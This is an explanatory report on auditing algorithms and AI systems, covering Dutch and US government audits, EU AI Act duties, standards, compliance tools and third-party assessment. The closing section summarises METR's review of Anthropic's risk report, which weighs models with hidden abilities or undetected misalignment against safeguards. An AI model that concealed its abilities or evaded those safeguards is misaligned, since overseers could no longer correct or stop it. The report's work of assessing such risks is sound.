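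The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to provide supporting documents. At least two auditors then rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, they rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. They sent their findings to the organisation for comment before the final verdict. The comments corrected at least one error, a statement in the draft report that the passport-photo office had no public privacy policy.

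An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any important element. The published chart contains 12 such elements, including monitoring, bias in the data, access rights and backups.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Verdict | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Pass | IT controls in order |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Pass | Agreement with the data supplier, regular monitoring |
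| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong | Pass | IT controls in order |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for Covid-19 business support | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps decide applications for housing benefit | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for state pensions | Fail | Weak IT controls |
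| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Fail | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Fail | Poor control over a supplier |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Fail | Poor control over a supplier, no privacy assessment |

In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), all three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. The most common weakness was in ordinary IT management. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In the more careful wording of the Dutch report, they could not tell whether only the people who needed access had it, or whether only the right people could change the algorithm.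 The Court did not report that anyone had misused this access. It had criticised the government's IT management for years, so the problem was not specific to algorithms.

Some organisations also assumed that an algorithm had worked if it produced no error messages. But an application can drop out of a large system without causing an error, and the applicant may then never get a decision. To detect this, staff need to compare the cases that enter the system with those that come out.

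### When only the supplier knows how the system works

The passport-photo office and the migration directorate had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms. The photo office's contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the software still worked properly or which features of a photograph it used. The Court warned that the software might reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others, but it had no evidence of whether this happened.

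The government later gave parliament more detail in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of questions and answers from the lower house. The software checks the size and position of the head and whether the eyes are level, and an official makes the final decision. If the official accepts a photograph against the software's recommendation, the government keeps the photograph and the official's reason for 16 years.

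Those records could provide evidence of outcomes without the supplier's help. An auditor could check whether officials overrule the software more often for some groups than for others. The auditor could also submit acceptable photographs of many different people and count the rejections. The office would still need better contract terms, because the supplier could change the software the day after the test.

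### What a pass or a fail meant

The judicial collection agency passed partly because it had a service-quality agreement with the vehicle registration authority, which supplies the addresses, and because it regularly monitored performance and disruptions. This is good evidence about the agency's process, but the Court gives no figure for how many fines go to the wrong person.

The Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm is a clearer example of one that passed without evidence of its results. It compares government databases and alerts a municipality when a welfare payment may be wrong. In October 2022, five months after the algorithm passed, the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the alerts, whether the alerts were correct or what happened as a result. The social affairs ministry had asked the agency for more information, partly because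 of the audit. The driver testing office had some evidence of results because it regularly checked samples of its algorithm's decisions. The government said these checks had found no shortcomings.

A fail can be just as hard to interpret. The justice minister pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective, and argued that the police had taken most of the others but not recorded them well enough. Under the Court's method, a control that an organisation can't demonstrate may count as ineffective, so the public verdict does not distinguish bad controls from badly documented ones. Reporting some results as undecidable, as in the housing-office example, would have made the difference clear. But some failings went beyond poor records, since the police had not done a privacy assessment and had collected nationality data that the forecasts did not use.

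The Court and the government also disagreed about how likely bias was. The Court argued that if the police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the crime data would reflect this and so would the forecasts. The government replied that the crime data came mainly from reports by the public. That reply is convincing for burglary, which victims have a reason to report, but less so for drug dealing, which the system also forecasts and which often has no victim to call the police. For some offences, comparing the forecasts with independent evidence, such as victim surveys, would help show whether they are biased.

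The migration directorate's minister asked why the Court considered a simple search function high-risk and how it could be biased at all, but promised an impact analysis. The search might miss more people whose names come from another alphabet, because those names can be spelled several ways, and officials might then register them twice or fail to find their files. The auditors could have tested this by taking several hundred people already on file and searching for them under different spellings of their names.

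The Netherlands Court of Audit called the first responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The State Secretary for Digitisation, a junior minister, took the findings more seriously and asked whether the six algorithms could safely stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. The departments' own technology and privacy officers said the algorithms could, and she accepted this self-assessment, which may have been right.

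The government's internal audit service had found similar problems that year. According to a later Tweede Kamer document, it reported that developers often set no clear criteria for an algorithm beforehand and that checks afterwards were mostly missing.

### The risks of switching an algorithm off

The Court originally chose two other algorithms but found they were no longer in use. From 2013 the benefits department had used a model to select the applications most likely to contain errors, up to the number that staff had time to check. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. The privacy regulator also found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Without the model, the department needed more people to check applications.

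The other was a tool that the Social Insurance Bank tested in 2019 to warn municipalities about possible misuse of personal care budgets, which people use to buy their own care. The results were promising, but the health minister stopped the pilot because using the tool nationally would have required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government had not decided whether to propose that change. In the meantime, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings.

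These cases support the Court's conclusion that switching off an algorithm has risks of its own, as Amsterdam also found when it ended Smart Check and went back to biased caseworkers. They do not show that either algorithm should have stayed on, because the Court reports no figures for the errors that staff missed afterwards or for the people who avoided an unjustified check. Auditors should check that a rollback plan covers both how to switch off the software and who will do its work afterwards. A benefits office, for example, needs to know who will check applications once its model is off.

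### A survey of 433 AI systems

In October 2024 the Court published a survey of AI at 70 government organisations. The organisations reported 433 systems in current or past use. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), 167 were experimental, 120 were in regular use and 141 were no longer in use.

For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system worked as well as expected, sometimes because nobody had set a goal beforehand. The police had the most systems, with 23. Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the public register of algorithms. Even if all of those were in regular use, the register would cover fewer than one in five of the systems the government regularly used.

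The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because the EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems. The organisations had put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" category.

Many of these classifications may be correct, because about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and did not directly affect the public. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it cannot show how many classifications were wrong. To find out, an auditor could classify a random sample of the systems without seeing the organisations' choices and then compare the two.

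The survey also gives a reason to be careful with performance claims. Organisations reported that 58% of the systems they had stopped using had worked as expected or better. They said they had stopped for reasons such as a lack of capacity for further development. These explanations are plausible, but the people who judged the systems a success had often worked on them.

### A privacy tool at Homeland Security

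In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a framework of 31 practices for federal agencies, each with questions for auditors and suggested evidence. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025) lists nine practices on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring. Harris, a GAO director, recommended them to the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose reported uses of AI had grown from 40 to 229 in a year.

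GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024) describes an audit of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). GAO first had trouble identifying a system to audit. DHS's public inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity. After several interviews and document requests, staff told GAO that one of the two was not AI. The officials who compiled the inventory thought it met the broad legal definition, and it was still listed months later. DHS had never checked whether the systems in the inventory were AI.

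The remaining system was Automated PII (personally identifiable information) Detection. Companies and governments use a DHS service to warn one another about cyber threats. Their warnings may contain a name or Social Security number that has nothing to do with the threat. The tool flags such details for analysts, who remove any that are unnecessary before the department shares the warning.

GAO chose 11 of its 31 practices and rated each on a five-step scale, based on how many of the relevant questions the agency could answer with evidence.

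| Rating | Practices |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Involving stakeholders, technical specifications, legal compliance, human supervision |
| Mostly implemented | Clear goals, documentation of components |
| Partially implemented | Roles and responsibilities, monitoring plan |
| Minimally implemented | Documentation of system tests |
| Not implemented | Sources of the development data, reliability of the data |

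Human supervision got the top rating because the agency had written procedures for analysts to review flagged warnings and policies to ensure they followed them. Staff had at first reviewed every warning that might contain personal information, but when there were too many, the agency reprogrammed the tool to send them only those with more than one type. A warning that contained just a person's name could therefore skip human review. The agency's documents showed that changes to the tool's rules had reduced false alarms, but GAO does not report how much personal information the tool missed before or after.

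The agency's monitoring plan got a partial rating because it covered the whole threat-sharing service but had no procedures or timetable for the detection tool itself. Officials described tests of the tool with artificial data and regular privacy reviews, but said they did not write separate plans for such small components. An audit item can prevent this kind of gap by naming the component. This matters because the service as a whole could run well even if the tool missed half the names.

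The agency had no evidence of where the development data came from. Officials thought that developers might have used invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The people involved had left, and the agency kept records for only three years, although development had begun in 2015. Officials still considered the data adequate, but neither they nor GAO could confirm this. A rule that deletes records after three years makes little sense for a system that stays in use for longer, and an auditor should ask about the retention rule before the records are gone.

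The test records were only slightly better. The agency supplied five test reports, but only two concerned the detection tool. One covered the human review function, and the other contained performance tests that the agency ran after it had put the latest version into use.

### How the agency closed the recommendations

The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO marked them as implemented between September 2024 and January 2025. Each of the department's agencies now has an official responsible for the accuracy of the AI inventory. The agency that runs the detection tool has written a monitoring plan, testing procedures and a description of who does what.

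The most useful change may be a dashboard that analysts check every month. It shows the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time between detecting personal information and sharing the warning. Before the audit, the agency did not measure speed, although sharing warnings quickly was one of the tool's main goals. The agency also tests the tool on names and numbers in a variety of formats. This testing matters because a tool that detects only common American names would protect some people better than others, and GAO's 11 practices did not include the one on bias in the data a system uses.

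The recommendation on data sources is harder to accept as solved. GAO asked the agency to document the data used to develop the tool, but the document that closed the recommendation describes how outside partners send in threat information and in what format. That explains what the tool processes today but does not appear to recover the lost history of its development. If nobody can reconstruct that history, a new test on known examples would be more useful than a better description of the data flow.

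The eight closures are good evidence that the agency wrote the documents and began to measure the tool's performance. GAO's summaries do not include the measurements, so the public still cannot tell how well the tool works.

### What neither audit measured

The Dutch auditors applied one framework to nine organisations, so they could show that poor control over access was a common problem. But their public report only summarises each verdict, although the police received the full set of ratings for their system. GAO's audit cannot show whether other agencies have the same weaknesses, but readers can see the evidence behind each of its ratings and trace each recommendation to the document that closed it.

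Both relied on documents and interviews with officials. This works well for finding out whether a procedure exists and who is responsible for it, and can also reveal that an agency has never measured something important. For example, the Dutch auditors found that the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether it was rejecting or approving the right applications.

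Neither office measured the effects itself. In the Dutch business support scheme, applications that the model rated low-risk were paid within five days, while the others had to wait for an official. The Court explains this delay but does not report how many honest applicants it affected or how long they waited. Neither audit reports interviews with the people whose applications or personal details the systems handled, who might have described harms missing from the agencies' records.

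Some of these effects would be fairly easy to measure. In the American case, an auditor could put invented personal details into 1,000 test warnings and count how many the tool missed. In the Dutch case, an auditor could recalculate a random sample of benefit decisions by hand. The sample would have to be large, because the benefits department's system calculates €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households. If 300 checks found no errors, the error rate could still be almost 1% by the rule of three, or about 57,000 households. If 3,000 checks found none, that upper limit would fall to about 5,700 households.

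## The European Union's documentation rules for high-risk systems

Government auditors in the Netherlands and the United States found systems without monitoring plans or test records, but much of what they checked was good practice rather than law. The European Union's AI Act makes many of the same practices legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. The main duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities will enforce them.

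The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, welfare decisions and policing. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI is high-risk if the safety of those products depends on it. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. New York City, by contrast, made employers responsible for auditing software they had bought.

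### One harm under seven duties

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The software puts people lower if they have a gap in their work history, and some of them have a gap because they were seriously ill. Recruiters read only the top 20 applications for each job, so a suitable person may miss an interview because of an old illness. To measure this harm, the vendor takes 1,000 applications that reached the top 20, adds an 18-month gap to a copy of each, and counts how many copies drop out of the top 20. (The company and its figures are invented.)

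| Duty | What the provider must do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | The vendor sets a limit of 50 dropped copies, finds 140, retrains the model and then finds 30 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Before release, write a file that demonstrates compliance | The file describes the harm, the retraining and both test results |
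| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | The software records each ranking, the model version and any change a recruiter makes |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand the output, override it and stop the system | Recruiters can see why an application ranks low and move it up |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and responsibilities | A named manager must approve the gap test before each release |
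| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Customers' recruiters read 200 low-ranked applications each quarter and report any suitable ones |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell customers | The vendor learns that an update has brought the penalty back, and restores the earlier version |

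Article 9 comes closest to an audit item, because the provider must choose metrics and thresholds before testing. But the provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a competitor that allowed 200 dropped copies could claim to have followed the same article.

The gap test misses other effects of illness. For example, people who have been ill may have worked part-time. To find out whether the software penalises them for that, the vendor may need to know which applicants had been ill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows providers to use sensitive data such as health records to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must not give other parties access to the records, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. An auditor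 who arrives later may therefore have only the vendor's summary of the test.

Annex IV lists nine kinds of information for the technical file, including the system's purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, accuracy for particular groups, later changes and the monitoring plan. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. These requirements are much more specific than the Nokia catalogue's guideline on documentation. However, a complete file may still not let an outsider rerun the gap test, because the annex requires only a description of the test data. The European Union lets small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger ones it calls small mid-caps, use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

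Documenting human oversight is easier than judging whether it works. The recruiters can override any ranking, but they never open applications below the top 20, so they miss the people who were unfairly ranked lower. An auditor could test the oversight by placing 20 suitable applications low in the ranking on a copy of the system and counting how many the recruiters find.

Suppose customers send in their quarterly reports late, and the vendor notices the faulty update only after eight months. It must then act immediately. Withdrawal stops further supply of the software, while recall takes it out of use at customers that already have it. The article doesn't mention rollback, but restoring the earlier version may be the quickest way to make the software comply again, if the vendor has kept that version. If the ranking broke discrimination law, the vendor may also have to report a serious incident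 to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it.

Article 20 does not require the vendor to find the people the software ranked unfairly. An employer that wanted to reconsider them would need the logs. Providers must keep the technical file for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months, so the logs from the first two months of the fault may be gone. An auditor should check that logs are kept for at least as long as the vendor could take to notice a problem.

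### Who checks

The CE mark on hiring software is based on the vendor's own assessment. The vendor of the ranking software compares its procedures and technical file with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

Some other systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. According to the European Union, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are currently the only Annex III uses that may need one. Even a biometric provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with a special legal status. For medical devices and other products, the existing product law determines the procedure. If that law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also applies standards that cover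 all of the Act's technical requirements for AI. If no such standards exist, it can use "common specifications", which the Commission adopts as substitutes.

Authorities can check a self-assessment later. National regulators supervise most high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises many of those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and appoint independent auditors. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can also obtain a provider's documentation through the regulator, so an equality body could ask to see the vendor's gap test. But someone must first have a reason to look, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that a gap in employment led to the rejection.

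A provider can also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover software that ranks applicants by profiling them. A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but the public will find it harder to question a doubtful one. New York City's law has a similar weakness, because employers there decide whether it covers them.

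### What a harmonised standard does

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system complying with it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. In a draft request to the standards bodies, the Commission limited the presumption to requirements that the standards "cover".

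Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Euronews (2025) that the standards "are not mandatory" but would make compliance much easier. A provider that does not use them must show in its technical file how it has met the requirements by other means.

Without a standard, it is hard to tell whether those other means are good enough, because the Act relies on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". The vendor allowed 50 dropped copies in 1,000, but a regulator might think the limit should have been 20, or that the vendor should have tested a three-year gap. A standard could specify how to choose the groups, how large the test must be and what the report must contain. It might still leave the limit to the provider, because an error rate that is tolerable in a music recommender could be disastrous in a medical scanner.

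The European Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the listing on 19 October.

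EN 18286 supports Article 17, which covers a provider's quality management, and other standards on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to follow. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that wrote the standard, overstates its current effect by saying that it "changes everything". In October 2026 the vendor could rely on a harmonised standard for its written procedures, but not for its gap test, its logs or the recruiters' ability to override a ranking. A biometric provider could not use EN 18286 alone to avoid a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

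Drafting the standards has taken longer than planned. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes interviews with 23 European AI providers, including the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral, and concludes that most organisations, especially small ones, would have had too little time between the arrival of the standards and the original deadline. In late November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

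### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both dates because the standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the law.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
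| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The new dates will not move automatically if the remaining standards are late again. The guidance on monitoring is due only three months before the first duties start, which leaves providers little time to follow it.

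The delay is defensible, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance with requirements that nobody had spelled out. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection, and some may wait much longer, because the duties do not apply to software put on the market before 2 December 2027 until the vendor significantly changes its design. Selling a single copy before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model. The rule could discourage vendors from redesigning old systems to make them fairer, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply. However, companies update AI products often, so many of these exemptions may not last.

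An auditor therefore has to establish the date of a system's first sale and its history of design changes before checking whether it complies. Companies with weaker records of both may find it easier to argue that their systems are exempt.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

While the European standards were late, companies could already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews that an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A certificate shows that an outside certifier examined this system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard.

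The certifier examines the organisation and does not certify its products. The vendor could hold a valid certificate while its software pushed people with career gaps out of the top 20. The certifier might have confirmed that the vendor had a procedure for testing updates and checked the records of three updates to a different product. Even if it had examined the ranking software, it would have checked whether the vendor followed its own procedure, and the vendor itself chose the limit of 50.

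A certificate is still useful evidence. If the vendor has a working procedure for approving releases, each gap test should have a dated record, and an auditor will know whom to ask for it. The auditor should first check whether the certificate's scope includes the team that makes the product. The organisation also chooses which of the standard's listed controls it needs and must justify leaving any out, so the auditor should ask for the list of chosen controls and the reasons for any exclusions, then request the test results for the version now in use.

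The certificate does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management that the Act requires, so it requested a separate European standard. The AI Office first indicated the mismatch in May 2024, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's newsletter article on the draft European standard. EN 18286 is closer to the law, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns the provider's procedures, so neither standard can replace a test of the ranking software.

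### Turning the duties into scores

COMPL-AI, a project by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tries to test language models directly against the Act. It translates the Act into 18 technical requirements. Benchmarks can measure 12 of them, including privacy, fairness, toxicity, resistance to cyberattack and whether a model identifies itself as an AI. Its developers stress that it is not official auditing software.

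The other six have no benchmark score. *VERA*, the paper on the dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas built on COMPL-AI, lists explainability, corrigibility and environmental impact among them. The first two have no agreed technical definition. An explanation that satisfies a data scientist may be useless to a rejected job applicant. Corrigibility means that people can correct or stop a system, which depends on the surrounding software and staff as well as the model. For the dashboard, named reviewers score explainability and corrigibility using a written guide.

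Environmental impact is hard to measure for a different reason. Energy use is easy to define, but only the developer may know how much energy a model's training used. The bank therefore measures the electricity that each test run consumes. One run on a small Llama model took 0.0169 kilowatt-hours, enough to power a 10-watt bulb for about an hour and 40 minutes. This is only a tiny part of the model's environmental impact. For the remaining three requirements, staff fill in a declaration, and the dashboard labels it as a declaration so that readers don't mistake it for a test result.

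The 12 scores also need to be read with care. The bank's researchers tested four small language models against five of the requirements and combined four of the results into a "Trust Factor" out of 100. The models scored between 58.9 and 67.0. But a substitute test gave every model a perfect score for robustness, and the privacy test scanned a set of artificial bank documents instead of the models' answers. These two results add 34.6 points to every total, whatever the model does. All four models fell in the middle, orange band because green starts at 70. If green had started at 65, three of them would have been green. The researchers describe the bands as policy choices, not properties of the Act.

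The scores also measure general language models, while most of the Act's high-risk duties apply to complete systems with a particular purpose. One of the fairness benchmarks tests how models predict people's incomes from old census records. A model could do well on that test and still mishandle career gaps when a vendor builds it into hiring software.

The dashboard was meant to help managers who approve models understand such results. At one meeting, a reviewer asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50, and somebody had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant answers. The researchers therefore asked ten employees to answer six questions about an evaluation from the raw files and six similar questions with the dashboard.

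| Measure | Raw files | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 60 | 27 | 42 |
| Typical time per question | 56 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Correctly counted the results in each band, out of 10 people | 1 | 9 |
| Correctly counted how much the evaluation covered, out of 10 people | 7 | 3 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but the gain in speed was not. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of both gains. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, and there was no evidence that any of the ten came from the compliance and risk staff the bank had built the tool for. The last row matters most for an audit. People using the dashboard were better at reading the verdicts but seemed worse at noticing how much was untested, although with ten participants that difference could be due to chance. A release page should therefore display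 the number of untested requirements as prominently as the overall score.

### Online compliance checkers

A small company that cannot afford a lawyer may use one of many online tools that offer to check whether an AI system complies with the Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12, including COMPL-AI and a questionnaire from the European Commission. One of the 12 reported more than 150,000 users a month.

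Eight of the tools were questionnaires. The researchers entered six cases into each and collected the 48 reports. The cases ranged from an email spam filter, which the Act hardly regulates, to software that detects employees' emotions, which it mostly prohibits. One case was a provider of CV-screening software, like the vendor in the example.

The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but they often did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer. This is a serious omission because the two have different duties. An employer that buys the ranking software is normally a deployer, but if it sells the software under its own name, it becomes the provider and needs the technical file. The amended Act then requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk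 uses of its system.

The tools covered risk classification better than data governance, robustness or cybersecurity. Their recommendations often repeated the legal duty without specifying who should do what. For example, a recommendation might be that the vendor set up a risk management system, but not that it test whether an 18-month gap changes an applicant's rank. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and could create a "false sense of compliance".

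The checkers also can't verify what users type, so a wrong answer about a system's purpose can produce a wrong but official-looking report. An auditor can treat a checker's report as evidence that somebody considered the law on a certain date, but should check whether the law has changed since. The September 2026 study of the checkers still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the remaining duties, although the EU had postponed the high-risk ones in July.

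## Outside assessors and the access they are given

Outside assessors can ask a company for evidence, whereas an online compliance checker relies on whatever the company types into it. But few assessors have the legal right to evidence that national audit offices have, so the company usually decides what they see. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University allowed for this in their method for assessing AI systems by making "inadequate access" the lowest of its four final grades.

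### How the Carnegie Mellon framework works

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trained outsiders could apply to many kinds of AI system, ideally after each stage of development. The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix, a table that matches six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and those the system affects) with the stages of a project. The table shows the assessor whom to question about, for example, monitoring or the choice of data.

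The assessor then interviews people from these groups and collects the data, source code, models and documents. The assessor next uses a maturity matrix, which describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one rating for process and another for outcome, so a team could get a good rating for how it chose its training data and a bad one for the data itself.

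Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one grade. With enough access, the assessor can find that the system falls short of basic expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice too. The lowest grade is "Inadequate access". This scale treats missing evidence more harshly than the housing-office example, where missing records made an audit item undecidable. Here, a company that hides its evidence gets a lower grade than one that shows its evidence and fails. The lower grade gives companies a reason to open their files only if somebody publishes it.

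The row on risks, harms and mitigations shows what the ratings require. The last column applies it to rollback plans for a tool that recommends people for housing assistance. (The plans are invented.)

| Level | Process: what the team considered | Outcome: what the mitigations look like | A rollback plan at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | No risks, harms or mitigations | None, although severe harms are very likely | None |
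| Basic | At least one likely and serious harm, with an attempt at a mitigation | Very general measures for some harms | "Go back to the old model if there are problems" |
| Intermediate | All the likely and serious harms, including misuse and whether the system favours one group | Fairly concrete measures for the most likely and serious harms | "If caseworkers reject more than 10% of a week's recommendations, restore the old model" |
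| Industry-leading | A "sufficient number" of harms, again including misuse and favouritism | Measures that staff could carry out without further instructions | The same trigger, with the person who decides, the commands to run, a four-hour limit and a procedure for rechecking recent recommendations |

The top process rating is vague. One assessor might take a "sufficient number" of harms to mean more than all the likely and serious ones, while another might accept fewer. The outcome column in this row rates the quality of the plan, not what happened when staff used it, so a team could write the best plan in the table without ever trying it. An assessor would still have to time a drill to find out whether the rollback works.

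The matrix also has a wording error in the row on whether a team used people's advice. Read literally, the row gives the top outcome rating to a team that incorporated none of the advice. Any sensible assessor would see what was meant, but a rubric meant to make different assessors agree needs careful wording.

### What the trials found

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents, which a large private company had already abandoned without deploying it. The researchers interviewed four employees. One said that the business had wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". The development team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users, who disliked it in testing.

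The second system helps a government agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. One wanted to know what happened to people after the model made its recommendations but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so much of its early history was hard to recover, as with the privacy tool at Homeland Security. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation with little money should pay for an assessment early, when people still remember their decisions and can change them cheaply.

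The 11 interviews lasted one to two hours each, so they took 11 to 22 hours of employees' time, not counting the time needed to prepare questions, analyse answers and write a report. Reading code and testing models would have added many more hours, but the researchers did neither. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so the trials tested only the half of the framework that concerns process. An outside assessor with the same access would probably have to award the lowest grade.

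The first trial is also weak evidence that the matrix can find problems, because the researchers used those interviews to design the matrix and then applied it to the same system. The second trial is a fairer test, but it didn't compare the matrix with another method, and an experienced manager who talked to the same seven people without a matrix might have noticed the same things. No applicant for housing assistance took part in the study, and one end-user doubted that applicants would understand the questions.

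The researchers also interviewed six experts on AI assurance, auditing or governance, five of whom worked or had worked for large financial or car companies. After a ten-minute presentation, the experts generally found the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. Three warned of mistakes, for example if assessors lacked the right skills or judged the same evidence differently. One of the three, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom" any past employer submitting to an outside assessment.

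That objection may be more damaging than any flaw in the matrix, because the method depends on companies agreeing to it. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts, and ten minutes is a short time to judge a detailed method. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, and NIST, the US standards agency, helped fund the research. Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory. To find out whether the framework improves AI systems, they would want to assign it to projects at random and follow those projects for years.

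### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had a narrower task in October 2026. It examined an argument by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that its own models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. The most capable was available only inside the company, so the public could not test it. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

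The argument has eight main claims. Some are about the models, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Others are about safeguards, such as that it is "somewhat likely" they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. Anthropic also claims to have thought of all the important ways a disaster could happen, which is as hard to check as whether the housing office had listed every harm. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is not an independent assessor because Anthropic made it.

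The estimated risk depends heavily on how readers interpret the verbal probabilities. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would work 70% of the time. That reader gets a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by this route. A reader who takes the same words to mean 5% and 55% gets 2.25%, more than seven times as much, and an assessor can't easily prove either reader wrong.

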